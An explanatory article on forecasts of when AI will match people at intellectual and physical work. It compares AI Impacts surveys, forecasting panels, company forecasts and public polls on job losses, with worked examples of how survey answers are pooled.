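# When will AI match people at all work? Fast and slow forecasts of artificial general intelligence and general robotic labour

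## What is being forecast, and who disagrees

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are trying to build it, and researchers, forecasters and company executives publish estimates of when somebody will succeed. The estimates run from next year to never, and some researchers say AGI is already here. Other forecasts are about when robots will be able to do the physical work of cleaners, electricians and nurses.

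Forecasters who look at the same machines can give dates decades apart, partly because they are predicting different events.

### The milestones

AGI has no agreed threshold. Hastings-Woodhouse, in *Why there’s so much disagreement about the timeline for advanced AI*, quotes OpenAI's definition, "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs panels of AI experts and of superforecasters (people with a proven record on short-range, mostly geopolitical questions), uses a more exact definition. It requires AI to outdo a professional in the top tenth of the field on 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a person, according to Lee (2026) in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*.

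Two other terms come from AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is AI that can do every task, unaided, better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour (FAOL) is the point at which, for any occupation, someone could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than people, whether or not any employer has bought such machines.

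The AI Futures Project, the research group behind a widely read scenario called *AI 2027*, forecasts when narrower events will happen inside AI companies. One is the arrival of an automated coder, which *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines as the point when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. No test score marks that point, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) concedes that it is unclear how long a task an AI would have to complete to qualify, or whether any finite length would be enough.

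*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the group's newest forecast, covers two more advanced systems. A company would rather have a "superhuman AI researcher" and no human researchers than the world's best human research team and no AI. A "top-expert-dominating AI" would beat the best human experts at virtually all tasks, and so could automate all white-collar work.

General robotic labour means robots able to do nearly any physical job a person can do, in ordinary surroundings and at competitive cost. It needs its own forecast because robots' manual skills have not kept pace with AI's reasoning. In October 2025, Hastings-Woodhouse wrote that language models could solve doctoral-level science questions, but no robot could reliably assemble furniture. The computer scientist Hans Moravec noticed the same imbalance in 1988.

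A hospital nurse's work is partly intellectual (reading charts, checking doses, deciding which patient to see first, writing the handover) and partly physical (inserting a cannula, turning a patient in bed). An automated coder would do none of it. AGI as the Forecasting Research Institute defines it could probably handle the charts, the doses and the handover, but the hospital would still need somebody at the bedside. AGI as OpenAI defines it might not be able to do any of the nurse's job, because a machine could outperform people at *most* valuable work and still be bad at nursing.

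HLMI covers every task. Read literally, that includes inserting the cannula, so HLMI requires a capable robot body that costs less than a nurse. General robotic labour would cover the bedside tasks, though a robot with good hands might still need a human nurse to direct it. FAOL arrives only when machines could do every job in full, including the nurse's. Even then, the ward might still employ nurses because patients want them or the law requires them.

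### Medians and conditions

A careful forecaster spreads probability over many years. If F(t) is the chance that the event has happened by year t, the median forecast is the year in which F reaches 50%. For a group, an analyst first has to construct the curve. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) describes how this is done with AI Impacts' data. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, and the analyst fits a continuous curve to each person's answers, then combines the curves into one. Both the fitting and the combining involve judgement.

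The early part of such a curve can lie very far from its middle. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report that researchers surveyed in 2023 gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. For FAOL the years were 2037 and 2116. A gap of 79 years between "one in ten" and "even odds" looks like confusion, but quite simple beliefs produce it. Suppose the event has the same small chance h of arriving in any given year. After n years,

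F = 1 − (1 − h)ⁿ

and reaching 50% takes about 6.6 times as long as reaching 10%, whatever the (small) value of h. Counted from 2023, the HLMI years are 4 and 24 years off, a ratio of 6. The FAOL years are 14 and 93 years off, a ratio of 6.6. So the pooled answers look much like a belief that HLMI has just under a 3% chance of arriving each year, and FAOL a little under 1%. Respondents need not have reasoned like this, and a crowd of confident people who contradict one another can also produce a stretched curve. The practical point is that "it could come by 2027" and "expect it around 2047" may both be fair descriptions of one and the same forecast.

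Forecast dates also depend on the conditions assumed. AI Impacts asked its respondents to assume that science continues undisrupted, which excludes wars, economic collapse and bans. A respondent who thinks those possible should give a later date without that assumption. Lifland and colleagues assume no substantial deliberate slowdown of AI development. They call for one in the same post, and their forecast would no longer apply if companies took that advice.

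The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a median year of 2050, but only on the condition that AGI arrives before 2100. That figure leaves out any chance they give to AGI arriving later or never, so quoting it without the condition makes their forecast sound earlier than it is. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, even odds of arriving by 2050. The forecaster's overall chance of AGI by 2050 is half of 80%, or 40%, so the overall median is later than 2050.

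### How the present systems are made

Most of these forecasts concern large language models and the software around them. Hastings-Woodhouse lists three inputs to training the models: data, algorithms and compute (the chips that do the arithmetic). Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, names four drivers of their progress.

The first is pretraining. A model starts as a huge network of adjustable numbers whose initial values are not useful. The training program gives it a stretch of text, has it predict the next fragment, and adjusts the numbers slightly to make the correct fragment more likely. By repeating this over an enormous quantity of text, the network learns grammar, facts and many common patterns of reasoning, because all of them help with prediction.

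Developers then train the model with reinforcement learning. They set it problems, score its attempts, and adjust the network so that whatever led to a high score becomes more likely. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that the method works best where nobody can dispute the score, which helps explain the rapid gains in mathematics and programming. Forecasters who expect slow progress stress this limit, because an ordinary job may have several acceptable answers, and the feedback may come late or from people who contradict each other.

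The other two drivers operate after training. Developers can let a model use more computation on a question, so that it writes out its reasoning at length, and perhaps tries several approaches, before it answers. They can also turn the model into an agent by adding software that carries out the commands it writes, such as searching the web, running a program or editing a file. The software feeds the results back to the model as new text, and the process repeats until the task is finished. This lets an agent work on a task for hours, rather than only reply as a chatbot does.

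Todd predicted in March 2025 that all four drivers would keep working through 2028, and in October 2026 he judged that they had so far. Researchers disagree about whether these drivers are enough for AGI. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports an October 2026 poll of 103 AI researchers by the news outlet Cybernews. In the poll, 52.4% thought AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% thought current methods suffice and 26.2% thought they might. The poll was small and conducted online, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

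### Who says what

*Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, covers the forecasts of AI company leaders and of Metaculus, a website that pools predictions from hundreds of people. It says the leaders have the best view of the next generation of models but also have reasons to hype their own work. Inc. Russia has since reported that Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%.

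AI Impacts collected the answers to its latest survey in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the survey as the 2024 round.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Date | When stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI company leaders (80,000 Hours) | AGI, definition unclear | Within 2–5 years | January 2025 |
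| Shane Legg, Google DeepMind (Inc. Russia) | AGI | 65% by 2028 | November 2026 |
| AI Futures Project (Lifland and colleagues) | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027, if no deliberate slowdown | November 2026 |
| AI Futures Project (Lifland and colleagues) | AI able to automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028, if no deliberate slowdown | November 2026 |
| Metaculus (80,000 Hours) | AGI, including robotic skills | 25% by 2029, 50% by 2033 | February 2026 |
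| Forecasting Research Institute's experts (Lee) | AGI, non-physical work only | 50% by 2050, if before 2100 | April–May 2026 |
| AI Impacts' researchers (Portfolio) | HLMI | 50% by 2042 | December 2024 |
| AI Impacts' researchers (Portfolio) | FAOL | 50% by 2098 | December 2024 |
| Long-run sceptics: slowest respondents to AI Impacts (80,000 Hours) | HLMI | Hundreds of years away | 2023 |
| Long-run sceptics: 3.9% of Cybernews's respondents (Playtech) | AGI | Never | October 2026 |

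### What definitions explain, and what they leave

The wording of a question alone can move a forecast by half a century. Researchers surveyed by AI Impacts put machines that can do every occupation (FAOL) 56 years after machines that can do every task (HLMI), even though an occupation is a bundle of tasks and the second kind of machine could presumably do every occupation too. According to Portfolio, the people who ran the survey are not sure why the gap is so large. 80,000 Hours guesses that respondents picture people keeping a few jobs, such as the priesthood, or are not thinking carefully about the questions.

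80,000 Hours also finds the Metaculus definition too strict, because it includes general robotic skills, which lag behind other AI skills, and too lax, because a system could meet it and still be unable to do most remote jobs or help automate science. Lee criticises the *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, for predicting "AGI 2027" without defining AGI, which leaves no clear way to score the prediction a year later. In the Cybernews poll, 22.3% of the researchers said that AGI already exists.

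Definitions explain much less of the gap between the AI Futures Project and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. The AI Futures Project's white-collar milestone is a machine that beats the best experts at virtually everything. The institute's is a machine that beats a top-tenth professional at 90% of non-physical work. The AI Futures Project expects its milestone to be reached about two decades sooner, even though it is harder. The institute's cost limit makes its milestone a little harder than it looks, and its panel answered in the spring of 2026, before the evidence that led the AI Futures Project to change its forecast in November. Those two differences are unlikely to explain a gap of twenty years.

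Forecasts are easier to compare when two groups answer the same question. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot study that asked how likely it was that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it made in the six from 2018 to 2024. The median answer was 20% among specialists in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of Anthropic's staff and 39% of US adults expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half of the staff, but only 5% of US workers, expect AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, though these answers are harder to compare because the two groups do different jobs.

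Interviews with AI researchers suggest the same. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), participants used terms such as "intelligence explosion" in fairly similar senses but still differed greatly on when one would happen and how fast. In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues conclude that definitions explain only part of the disagreement, and that people in the same organisation with the same data often reach very different views. Language models drafted most of that report and its human authors checked it, so it is better read as a summary of the debate than as new evidence.

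In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, reported on an 11-week visit by four of its researchers to Anthropic. It concluded that the company was progressing very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Within a week of the report, Lifland had moved his median forecast for a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, the blogger Zvi considered the same report and put the chance of reaching that milestone in 2027 somewhat below half.

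In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam rejects the curves behind such forecasts. He argues that benchmarks favour tasks that a program can mark right or wrong, while real work is messier. His evidence is OpenAI's data on its own internal use of AI. The length of real tasks that AI could complete there 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the *AI 2027* scenario or an extension of METR's trend would predict.

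## Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts has asked published AI researchers nearly the same questions four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024. It writes to every author at leading publication venues whose contact details it can find, rather than choosing experts by reputation. The first two rounds covered two machine-learning conferences (NeurIPS and ICML), and the later rounds covered six venues. Katja Grace, who has led all four rounds, writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that respondents get about $50, several reminders, and an invitation that describes the subject only as "the future of AI progress".

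The 2023 round received 2,778 responses, up from 738 the year before. Portfolio reports that for the latest round, the team wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in the six venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies, removed people it had invited by mistake, and analysed 1,580, or 8% of the invitation list. AI Impacts also reports 1,580 respondents in its summary of the round.

| Round | Venues | Response rate | 50% year for HLMI | 50% year for FAOL | Gap |
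|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2 | Somewhat above 15% | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2 | About 17% | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 6 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 6 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The years for the first three rounds are those of Grace and colleagues in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, and those for 2024 are Portfolio's. (The first report of the 2022 round, *2022 ai expert survey results* (2022), put HLMI at 2059, and some accounts still use that year.)

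The HLMI date moved by one year between 2016 and 2022. It then came forward by thirteen years in about fifteen months, and by another five in the next fourteen months. ChatGPT and two public letters about the dangers of AI appeared between the 2022 and 2023 rounds. Respondents from the four new venues held similar opinions to those from the original two, so the larger invitation list does not explain the jump.

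Forecasts for nearer, more specific achievements hardly changed over the same period. The 2022 and 2023 surveys both asked about 32 tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a good school history essay. The expected date came forward by one year on average, though it moved later for 11 of the tasks. Respondents expected most of these tasks within a decade, so one year is roughly a tenth of the wait, whereas the wait for HLMI shrank by more than a third. Researchers may have learned something in 2023 about the general direction of AI that forecasts for specific tasks do not reflect. Or they may have no firm views about the 2040s, so that one year of striking news changes their answers a lot.

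An older survey gives some support to the second reading. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), experts surveyed in 2012 and 2013 gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by around 2040 to 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075. Their milestone was easier, since it required a machine to do most human professions about as well as a typical person. Even so, the date experts gave in 2012 is close to the one they gave in 2024, and the dates they gave in between were later.

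### From three answers to one date

Analysts construct the years in the table from respondents' answers, and no respondent gave those years directly. Each respondent supplies three pairs of a year and a probability, which the survey collects in one of two ways. The "fixed-probabilities" version of the questionnaire asks how many years it will take for the chance of the event to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The "fixed-years" version asks how likely the event is within certain periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years.

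The analysts fit a gamma distribution to each person's answers. This curve starts at zero and climbs towards 100%, with one adjustable number for the shape of the climb and another that stretches it along the time axis. To combine the curves, the analysts take the mean of their probabilities for each future year. The published date is the year in which this mean reaches 50%.

Suppose three researchers answer the fixed-probabilities version like this:

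| Researcher | Years to 10% | Years to 50% | Years to 90% | Chance within 39 years, from the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 20 | 46 | 84% |
| B | 10 | 30 | 70 | 64% |
| C | 95 | 300 | 700 | 2% |

These answers all lie close to gamma curves of the same shape,

F(t) = 1 − (1 + t/θ)e^(−t/θ)

where t is the number of years from now and θ, the stretch, is about 12 years for A, 18 for B and 179 for C. The mean of 84%, 64% and 2% is 50%, so by AI Impacts' method this group expects the event in 39 years.

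Other methods are just as easy to defend. Taking the middle respondent's 50% date gives 30 years. Averaging the three dates gives 117 years, and their geometric mean, which suits quantities that differ by multiples, gives 56. The advantage of averaging probabilities is that no single person can move the result very far. If C had said 3,000 years instead of 300, the pooled date would move from 39 years to 40, while the plain average of the dates would exceed 1,000.

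Tom Adamczewski's survey reanalysis, published by AI Impacts (2024), examines choices of this kind. Fitting the curves needs as much care as the averaging. If researcher C were asked the fixed-years version, the answers would be roughly 0% within 10 years, 1% within 20 and 3% within 50. A curve of the shape used above that passes through the 50-year point reaches 50% after about 310 years, while one through the same point with a constant yearly chance, also a gamma curve, takes about 1,140. The two curves differ by less than one percentage point at each of the three periods the survey asked about, so C's answers barely distinguish them.

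This affects FAOL much more than HLMI. In 2023 the pooled HLMI date was 24 years away, well inside the range of the questions. The FAOL date was 93 years away, but people who got the fixed-years version usually gave no estimates beyond 50 years. Their probabilities for later years come from the fitted curve, so a date such as 2116 depends partly on which curve the analysts chose.

The published charts also show a 95% confidence band around the average, and the band is narrower for 2023 than for 2022. Grace and colleagues warn that it narrowed because the sample was larger, not because the researchers agreed more.

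### Every task, or every occupation

In all four rounds, the dates given for HLMI and FAOL were oddly far apart, by at least 56 years. Different people gave the two dates, but AI Impacts assigned the questions at random (in 2023, 1,714 people answered about HLMI and 774 about FAOL), so the two groups should hold much the same beliefs. The gap must therefore come from the questions.

The definitions offer little help. Both tell respondents to ignore cases where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and both add, "Think feasibility, not adoption." 80,000 Hours suggests that people were picturing priests who keep their jobs, but this explanation works only if respondents disregarded those instructions. The same is true of explanations based on economic reasons why employers might be slow to automate.

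Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption, so answers to the FAOL question could allow for wars and bans. That should push FAOL forecasts later, but hardly by 69 years. If each event has a constant yearly chance, the 2023 answers imply a 16% chance of FAOL by 2047, against 50% for HLMI. For the missing instruction to explain that whole difference, respondents would have to believe that disruption has about a two-in-three chance of preventing full automation by 2047, which few of them can have believed.

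The order of the questions seems a more promising explanation. Before the FAOL question, respondents had to estimate when machines would be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also had to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated and estimate a date for it. A respondent who has just predicted that midwives, for example, won't be replaceable until 2100 can't consistently predict full automation before then. No such questions preceded the HLMI question. In principle, both dates should depend on the hardest work to automate, so if this explanation is right, the FAOL answers may be more carefully considered.

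Respondents may also picture different things when they read "task" and "occupation". The tasks elsewhere in the survey are short and well defined, like assembling Lego from instructions. An occupation includes emergencies, difficult customers and responsibility for what happens next month. A respondent who imagines "every task" as a very long list of short tasks will give an earlier date than one who imagines a surgeon's whole career. Grace and colleagues do not claim to know which explanation is right, and their data cannot show it because the survey did not vary these features one at a time.

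The surveys deliberately varied one feature of the question, and this change in wording alone had a large effect. In 2023, respondents put HLMI 17 years away when given the fixed-probabilities version and 34 years away when given the fixed-years version. The fixed-years version had also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022. This effect cannot explain the gap between HLMI and FAOL, because half the respondents to each question got each version, but it makes a large unexplained gap less surprising. The 2023 results also give some reason to trust the *change* between rounds, since even the 34-year wait was shorter than the wait both groups together had given in 2022.

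The 2023 survey also allows a third estimate, which uses neither definition. It asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they started working in it. Extending that pace without acceleration gave a median of 19 more years, much closer to the HLMI answer of 24 years than to the FAOL answer of 93. This does not quite support the HLMI date, because the median area may reach human level in 19 years while slower areas take longer, and a machine that can do everything needs all of them.

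Zvi's *AI Impacts Survey* discusses the 2023 round under the heading "A Very Large Survey Full of Contradictions". Sarma and colleagues count sensitivity to framing among the main weaknesses of expert surveys. AI Impacts accepts this criticism. Grace writes that experts' predictions are inconsistent across framings, and that experts differ so widely that most individuals must be fairly inaccurate, even if the average is good. Her team therefore keeps asking the question in several ways.

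News stories tend to quote only the HLMI date. AI Impacts did the same in its first report on the 2022 survey, and later described leaving out the FAOL answers as a bias in its headline figure. The same criticism applies to anyone who now says that researchers expect human-level AI by 2042, because the FAOL question in the same survey gives 2098. No one has shown that either wording better captures what researchers believe.

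### Who answered, and when

Most researchers invited to take AI Impacts' surveys do not reply. Critics objected to the low response rate when it was 15%, and by the 2024 round it had fallen to 10%. If researchers who are excited or alarmed about AI are more likely to respond, the published forecasts will be too early.

Grace replies that such response rates are normal. She cites an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median rate of 26%, but only about 10% could be expected for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations. A similar recent survey of AI researchers got 4%. In 2023, 95% of the people who answered any question reached the last page, and they had few clues about the content before they began.

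A survey with a normal response rate can still have a biased sample, so the size of the bias matters more. In the discussion under *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano asked critics to estimate it, and considered a case in which worried researchers are three times as likely to respond as others. If researchers who expect HLMI by a certain year were likewise three times as likely to respond, and made up half of the respondents, they would make up only a quarter of the whole field. A bias that strong would move the pooled date by many years.

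There is no sign of a response bias that strong, but the evidence is weaker for the forecast dates than for the risk estimates. Grace's best test concerns the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The median estimate of that risk was 5% among respondents who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines, the same as for the whole sample, so the result cannot be due to enthusiasts for the topic. Her FAQ has no equivalent test for HLMI or FAOL, but it does compare respondents with non-respondents on a few personal characteristics. People who took their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely as average to respond, and they expected HLMI sooner, so correcting for this would make the pooled date slightly earlier. In 2024 the team also invited people who declined to take part to explain why. Only twelve of the many thousands of non-participants did, and two of them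 gave reasons connected with their opinions about AI.

Apart from those twelve replies, all of this analysis covers the 2023 round or earlier ones. The latest dates come from a round with a lower response rate, which nobody has examined as closely.

Another complaint is that the survey under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, who build the most advanced systems. According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran it agree that it probably does, because these companies publish less and less at the venues AI Impacts draws its list from. Researchers at these companies would very likely give earlier dates. NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery* reports that in the August 2026 poll of Anthropic's staff, the 1,334 respondents expected AI to be able to do 75% of their work by 2030, while US workers expected 28% for theirs. Field, Douglas and Krueger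 (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from companies and universities for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found the academics more sceptical that AI progress would become explosive.

However, adding more company staff would not change the pooled date much. Suppose they made up a tenth of the sample and on average gave HLMI a 90% chance by 2042. The pooled probability for that year would rise from 50% to 54%, and the 50% date would come forward by about two years. A better argument for fast forecasts is that employees of these companies use systems that outsiders have not seen, so their opinions should carry more weight than those of other researchers. But Sarma and colleagues mention that people who choose a career in AI may be unusually optimistic about what the field can do, which could make their forecasts too early. This bias applies to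 the whole sample, and presumably most strongly to the staff of companies whose stated aim is AGI.

The answers were also about 21 months old when AI Impacts published them in September 2026. Opinion may have changed since, and the earlier surveys show no steady rate to extrapolate. At the pace of 2016 to 2022, the HLMI date would still be 2042, but at the pace between the 2022 and 2024 rounds, it would now be about 2029. The 2024 round is good evidence of what published researchers thought at the end of that year, but using it to summarize expert opinion in late 2026 assumes that opinion has not changed much since, which nobody has checked.

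### Whether current methods are enough

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed 475 people, most of them academics, for its 2025 panel report on the future of AI research. Most (76%) thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI.

Slow forecasters often cite this result, and it is good evidence against the claim that the field agrees on scaling. But the question did not ask for a date, and a researcher could doubt that larger versions of present models would be enough while still expecting AGI soon from new training methods or better software around the models. The choice of respondents also matters. Grace notes that AAAI's own conference covers a wider range of AI topics than the main machine-learning conferences do, and researchers who work on alternatives to large neural networks have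 more reason than most to think that alternatives are necessary.

The Cybernews poll of October 2026 allows a rough check because it asked about both methods and dates. Besides the 22.3% who thought AGI already exists, Playtech reports that 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five. In total, 66% thought AGI had arrived or would arrive within five years. These 66% and the 52.4% who thought AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough add up to about 118%, so at least 18% of respondents must have held both views. Presumably they expect the breakthrough soon or think it has just happened.

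The poll's dates are far earlier than those of AI Impacts, but its milestone was easier to reach. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not specifically trained for. Such a system need not do every task, work more cheaply than people, or have a body.

With 103 respondents, the margin of error on the 52.4% is about ten percentage points either way even if the sample was random, which it may not have been, because the online poll was open to anyone who had contributed to a preprint. The difference between the AAAI's 76% and Cybernews's 52.4% does not show that researchers are becoming more confident in current methods. The AAAI asked whether scaling would succeed, while Cybernews asked whether current methods suffice and let people answer that they might. The two organisations also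 polled different people, more than a year apart.

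## How expectations differ between countries

AI researchers' forecasts depend partly on where they went to university. In AI Impacts' 2016 survey, respondents with a first degree from Asia gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 30 years, by 2046, while those with a first degree from North America gave it the same chance within 74 years, by 2090. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports almost the same gap between the two countries with the most respondents, with 28 years for China and 76 for the United States.

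The general public's expectations also differ between countries, but a 37-country poll in 2026 covered job losses, not what machines will be able to do. Whether machines could do every job, whether jobs will disappear, and whether people welcome AI are separate questions, and public opinion in a country on one of them poorly predicts opinion on the others.

### Researchers educated in Asia and elsewhere

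Grace and colleagues grouped respondents to the 2016 survey by the region where they were undergraduates, as a stand-in for country of origin. Many of the Asian respondents had since moved abroad to study or work, so the gap is not between Asian and American laboratories. Of the 352 researchers who took part, 259 answered the HLMI question. About 30% of respondents had an Asian first degree and 25% a North American one. If those shares also held for the HLMI question, the two dates are based on about 80 Asian and 65 North American respondents.

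When Grace and colleagues adjusted for gender, citations, years in research and the version of the question, North American-educated respondents still gave waits about 2.9 times as long as Asian-educated ones, and Europeans gave waits about 1.7 times as long as the Asian-educated group. The gap therefore does not come from Asian respondents being younger or less prominent. By comparison, the fixed-years version of the question made waits about 1.4 times as long.

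The supplement to the survey also gives regional figures for FAOL and for four occupations:

| Years from 2016 to a 50% chance that machines could replace | Asia | Europe | North America | North America ÷ Asia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck drivers | 10.2 | 13.2 | 10.6 | 1.0 |
| Retail salespeople | 10.0 | 18.8 | 20.2 | 2.0 |
| Surgeons | 31.4 | 46.4 | 41.0 | 1.3 |
| AI researchers | 109.0 | 80.0 | 123.6 | 1.1 |
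| Every occupation (FAOL) | 104.2 | 130.8 | 168.6 | 1.6 |

The two groups nearly agree about truck drivers and AI researchers, but their forecasts differ by a factor of two for shop staff and 2.5 for HLMI. If Asian-educated researchers simply shortened every forecast by habit, the ratio in the last column would be about 2.5 in every row.

The rows are too noisy to support a theory about particular jobs, though. Only 97 people answered the FAOL question, perhaps 30 of them with an Asian first degree and 25 with a North American one. Two of the figures also contradict each other, because the Asian-educated group expected machines to be able to do every occupation about five years before they could replace AI researchers, whose job is one of those occupations.

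The wording of the question affected forecasts more than the researchers' region did. Asian-educated researchers put full automation of labour (FAOL) 104 years away, 30 years later than North Americans put high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The puzzling gap between "every task" (HLMI) and "every occupation" (FAOL) appears in both groups, at 74 years in one and 95 in the other, so a misreading peculiar to one region can't explain it.

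### Whether the gap has lasted

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that Asian-educated researchers expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) significantly sooner than North American-educated ones in AI Impacts' 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys. In 2023, the 624 Asian-educated respondents expected it 11 years earlier than all other respondents combined (499 educated in Europe, 414 in North America and 72 elsewhere).

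The 44-year and 11-year gaps are not directly comparable, because the first is between Asia and North America alone, and the second is between Asia and a group that is half European. The gap probably did narrow somewhat, since the whole sample's wait for HLMI fell from 45 years to 24. If the pooled wait is roughly a weighted average, the 2023 figures imply a wait of about 17 years for researchers educated in Asia and 28 for the rest.

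A separate survey gives weaker evidence that expectations differ by region. In late 2019, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, asked 289 researchers when machines would collectively do over 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. Respondents educated in Asia expected a wait 49% shorter than those educated in North America did. But when the analysis also included features of the survey, the only statistically significant predictor of the answers was the version of the question.

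I would not read that as a refutation. If versions are assigned at random, as in AI Impacts' surveys, the version can't be the hidden cause of a regional gap. Adding variables to an analysis of 289 people can also make each estimate less precise, so a real difference may stop being statistically significant.

The pooled HLMI date came forward by fourteen years between 2016 and 2023, and little or none of that shift came from the larger share of Asian-educated respondents. Among respondents whose region is known, that share rose from about 33% to 39%. With a regional gap of 11 years, six extra percentage points would move the pooled date by less than a year. The pooled date in 2023 was 2047, one year later than the Asian-educated group had given in 2016. The sample as a whole had therefore reached that group's earlier opinion, though this doesn't show that the group was right.

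None of these surveys establishes why the gap exists. Translation is an unlikely cause, because everyone in the samples publishes at English-language conferences. National research policy does not readily explain the gap either, because many of the Asian-educated respondents work abroad. Asian-educated respondents may have grown up with faster technological change, or read "every task" more narrowly, but the surveys did not test either idea. The samples also do not represent all researchers in Asia, since someone who publishes mainly in Chinese or Japanese journals would not have received an invitation.

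### What the public expects for jobs

Pew Research Center's *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (2026) covers 37 countries. Pew, an American polling organisation, interviewed 42,151 adults in 36 of them between February and May 2026, and took its US figures from separate surveys. The US version of the jobs question, which Pew Research Center (2026) published in August, asks whether AI will lead to more or fewer jobs in the country over the next 20 years. People can also answer that it will not make much difference or that they are not sure.

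In 34 of the 37 countries, more people expected AI to cut jobs than to add them. Search Engine Journal's *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds* reports that across all the countries, a median of 46% expected fewer jobs, 9% expected more, and 25% were unsure.

| Country | Fewer jobs | More jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | 76% | 4% |
| South Korea | 76% | 7% |
| United States | 71% | 5% |
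| United Kingdom | 61% | 7% |
| Canada | 61% | 6% |
| Peru | 57% | 9% |
| Median of 37 countries | 46% | 9% |
| India | 29% | 21% |
| Nigeria | 26% | 27% |

Business Standard's *India less worried about AI job losses than other countries* gives the figures for India, the Russian news site APN (2026) gives those for Nigeria, and Rediff's *Who Fears AI Most?* (2026) gives those for the other countries. Nigeria was the only country where "more jobs" led, and its lead of one percentage point is too small to mean much.

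The United States is the only country where Pew had asked the question before. Pew Research Center's *More Americans think AI will take people’s jobs than 2 years ago* shows that the share of Americans expecting fewer jobs rose from 64% in August 2024 to 71% in June 2026, while the share expecting more jobs stayed at 5%. The increase was offset by declines in the shares who expected little difference (from 14% to 10%) or were unsure (from 16% to 14%).

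Pew's question and the FAOL question measure different things. "Fewer jobs" could mean losing 2% of jobs or all of them. Someone who believes machines will be able to do everything by 2046 might still expect governments to protect employment, while someone who believes AI will only ever do a third of each job might expect employers to dismiss a third of their staff. The 46% is therefore very weak evidence of when people expect AGI, although the 20-year period happens to end close to the date AI researchers give for HLMI.

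For the same reason, the 71% of Americans who expect fewer jobs do not contradict the US workers polled by Sacher and colleagues, who had low expectations of what AI could do in their own jobs. That poll asked about 2030, a much nearer date, and jobs can disappear long before machines can do most of the work.

### Income and awareness

The share of people expecting fewer jobs is generally higher in richer countries. According to Search Engine Journal, the median is 55% across 18 high-income countries and 36% across 18 middle-income ones, and the correlation with GDP per person is 0.60. A linear fit on GDP per person would therefore account for 36% of the variation between countries (0.60 squared). Singapore, with a GDP per person close to $100,000, is at 46%, the median for all 37 countries. Peru, a middle-income country, is above the high-income median.

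Income may matter partly because people in richer countries have heard more about AI. The median share of people who have heard or read a lot about it is 50% in high-income countries and 27% in middle-income ones. Business Standard reports that the share in India is 13%, and that 39% of people there have heard nothing about AI. Pew Research Center found that people who know less about AI are generally more likely to be unsure how it will affect jobs. Pew also attributes much of the difference between richer and poorer people within middle-income countries to this.

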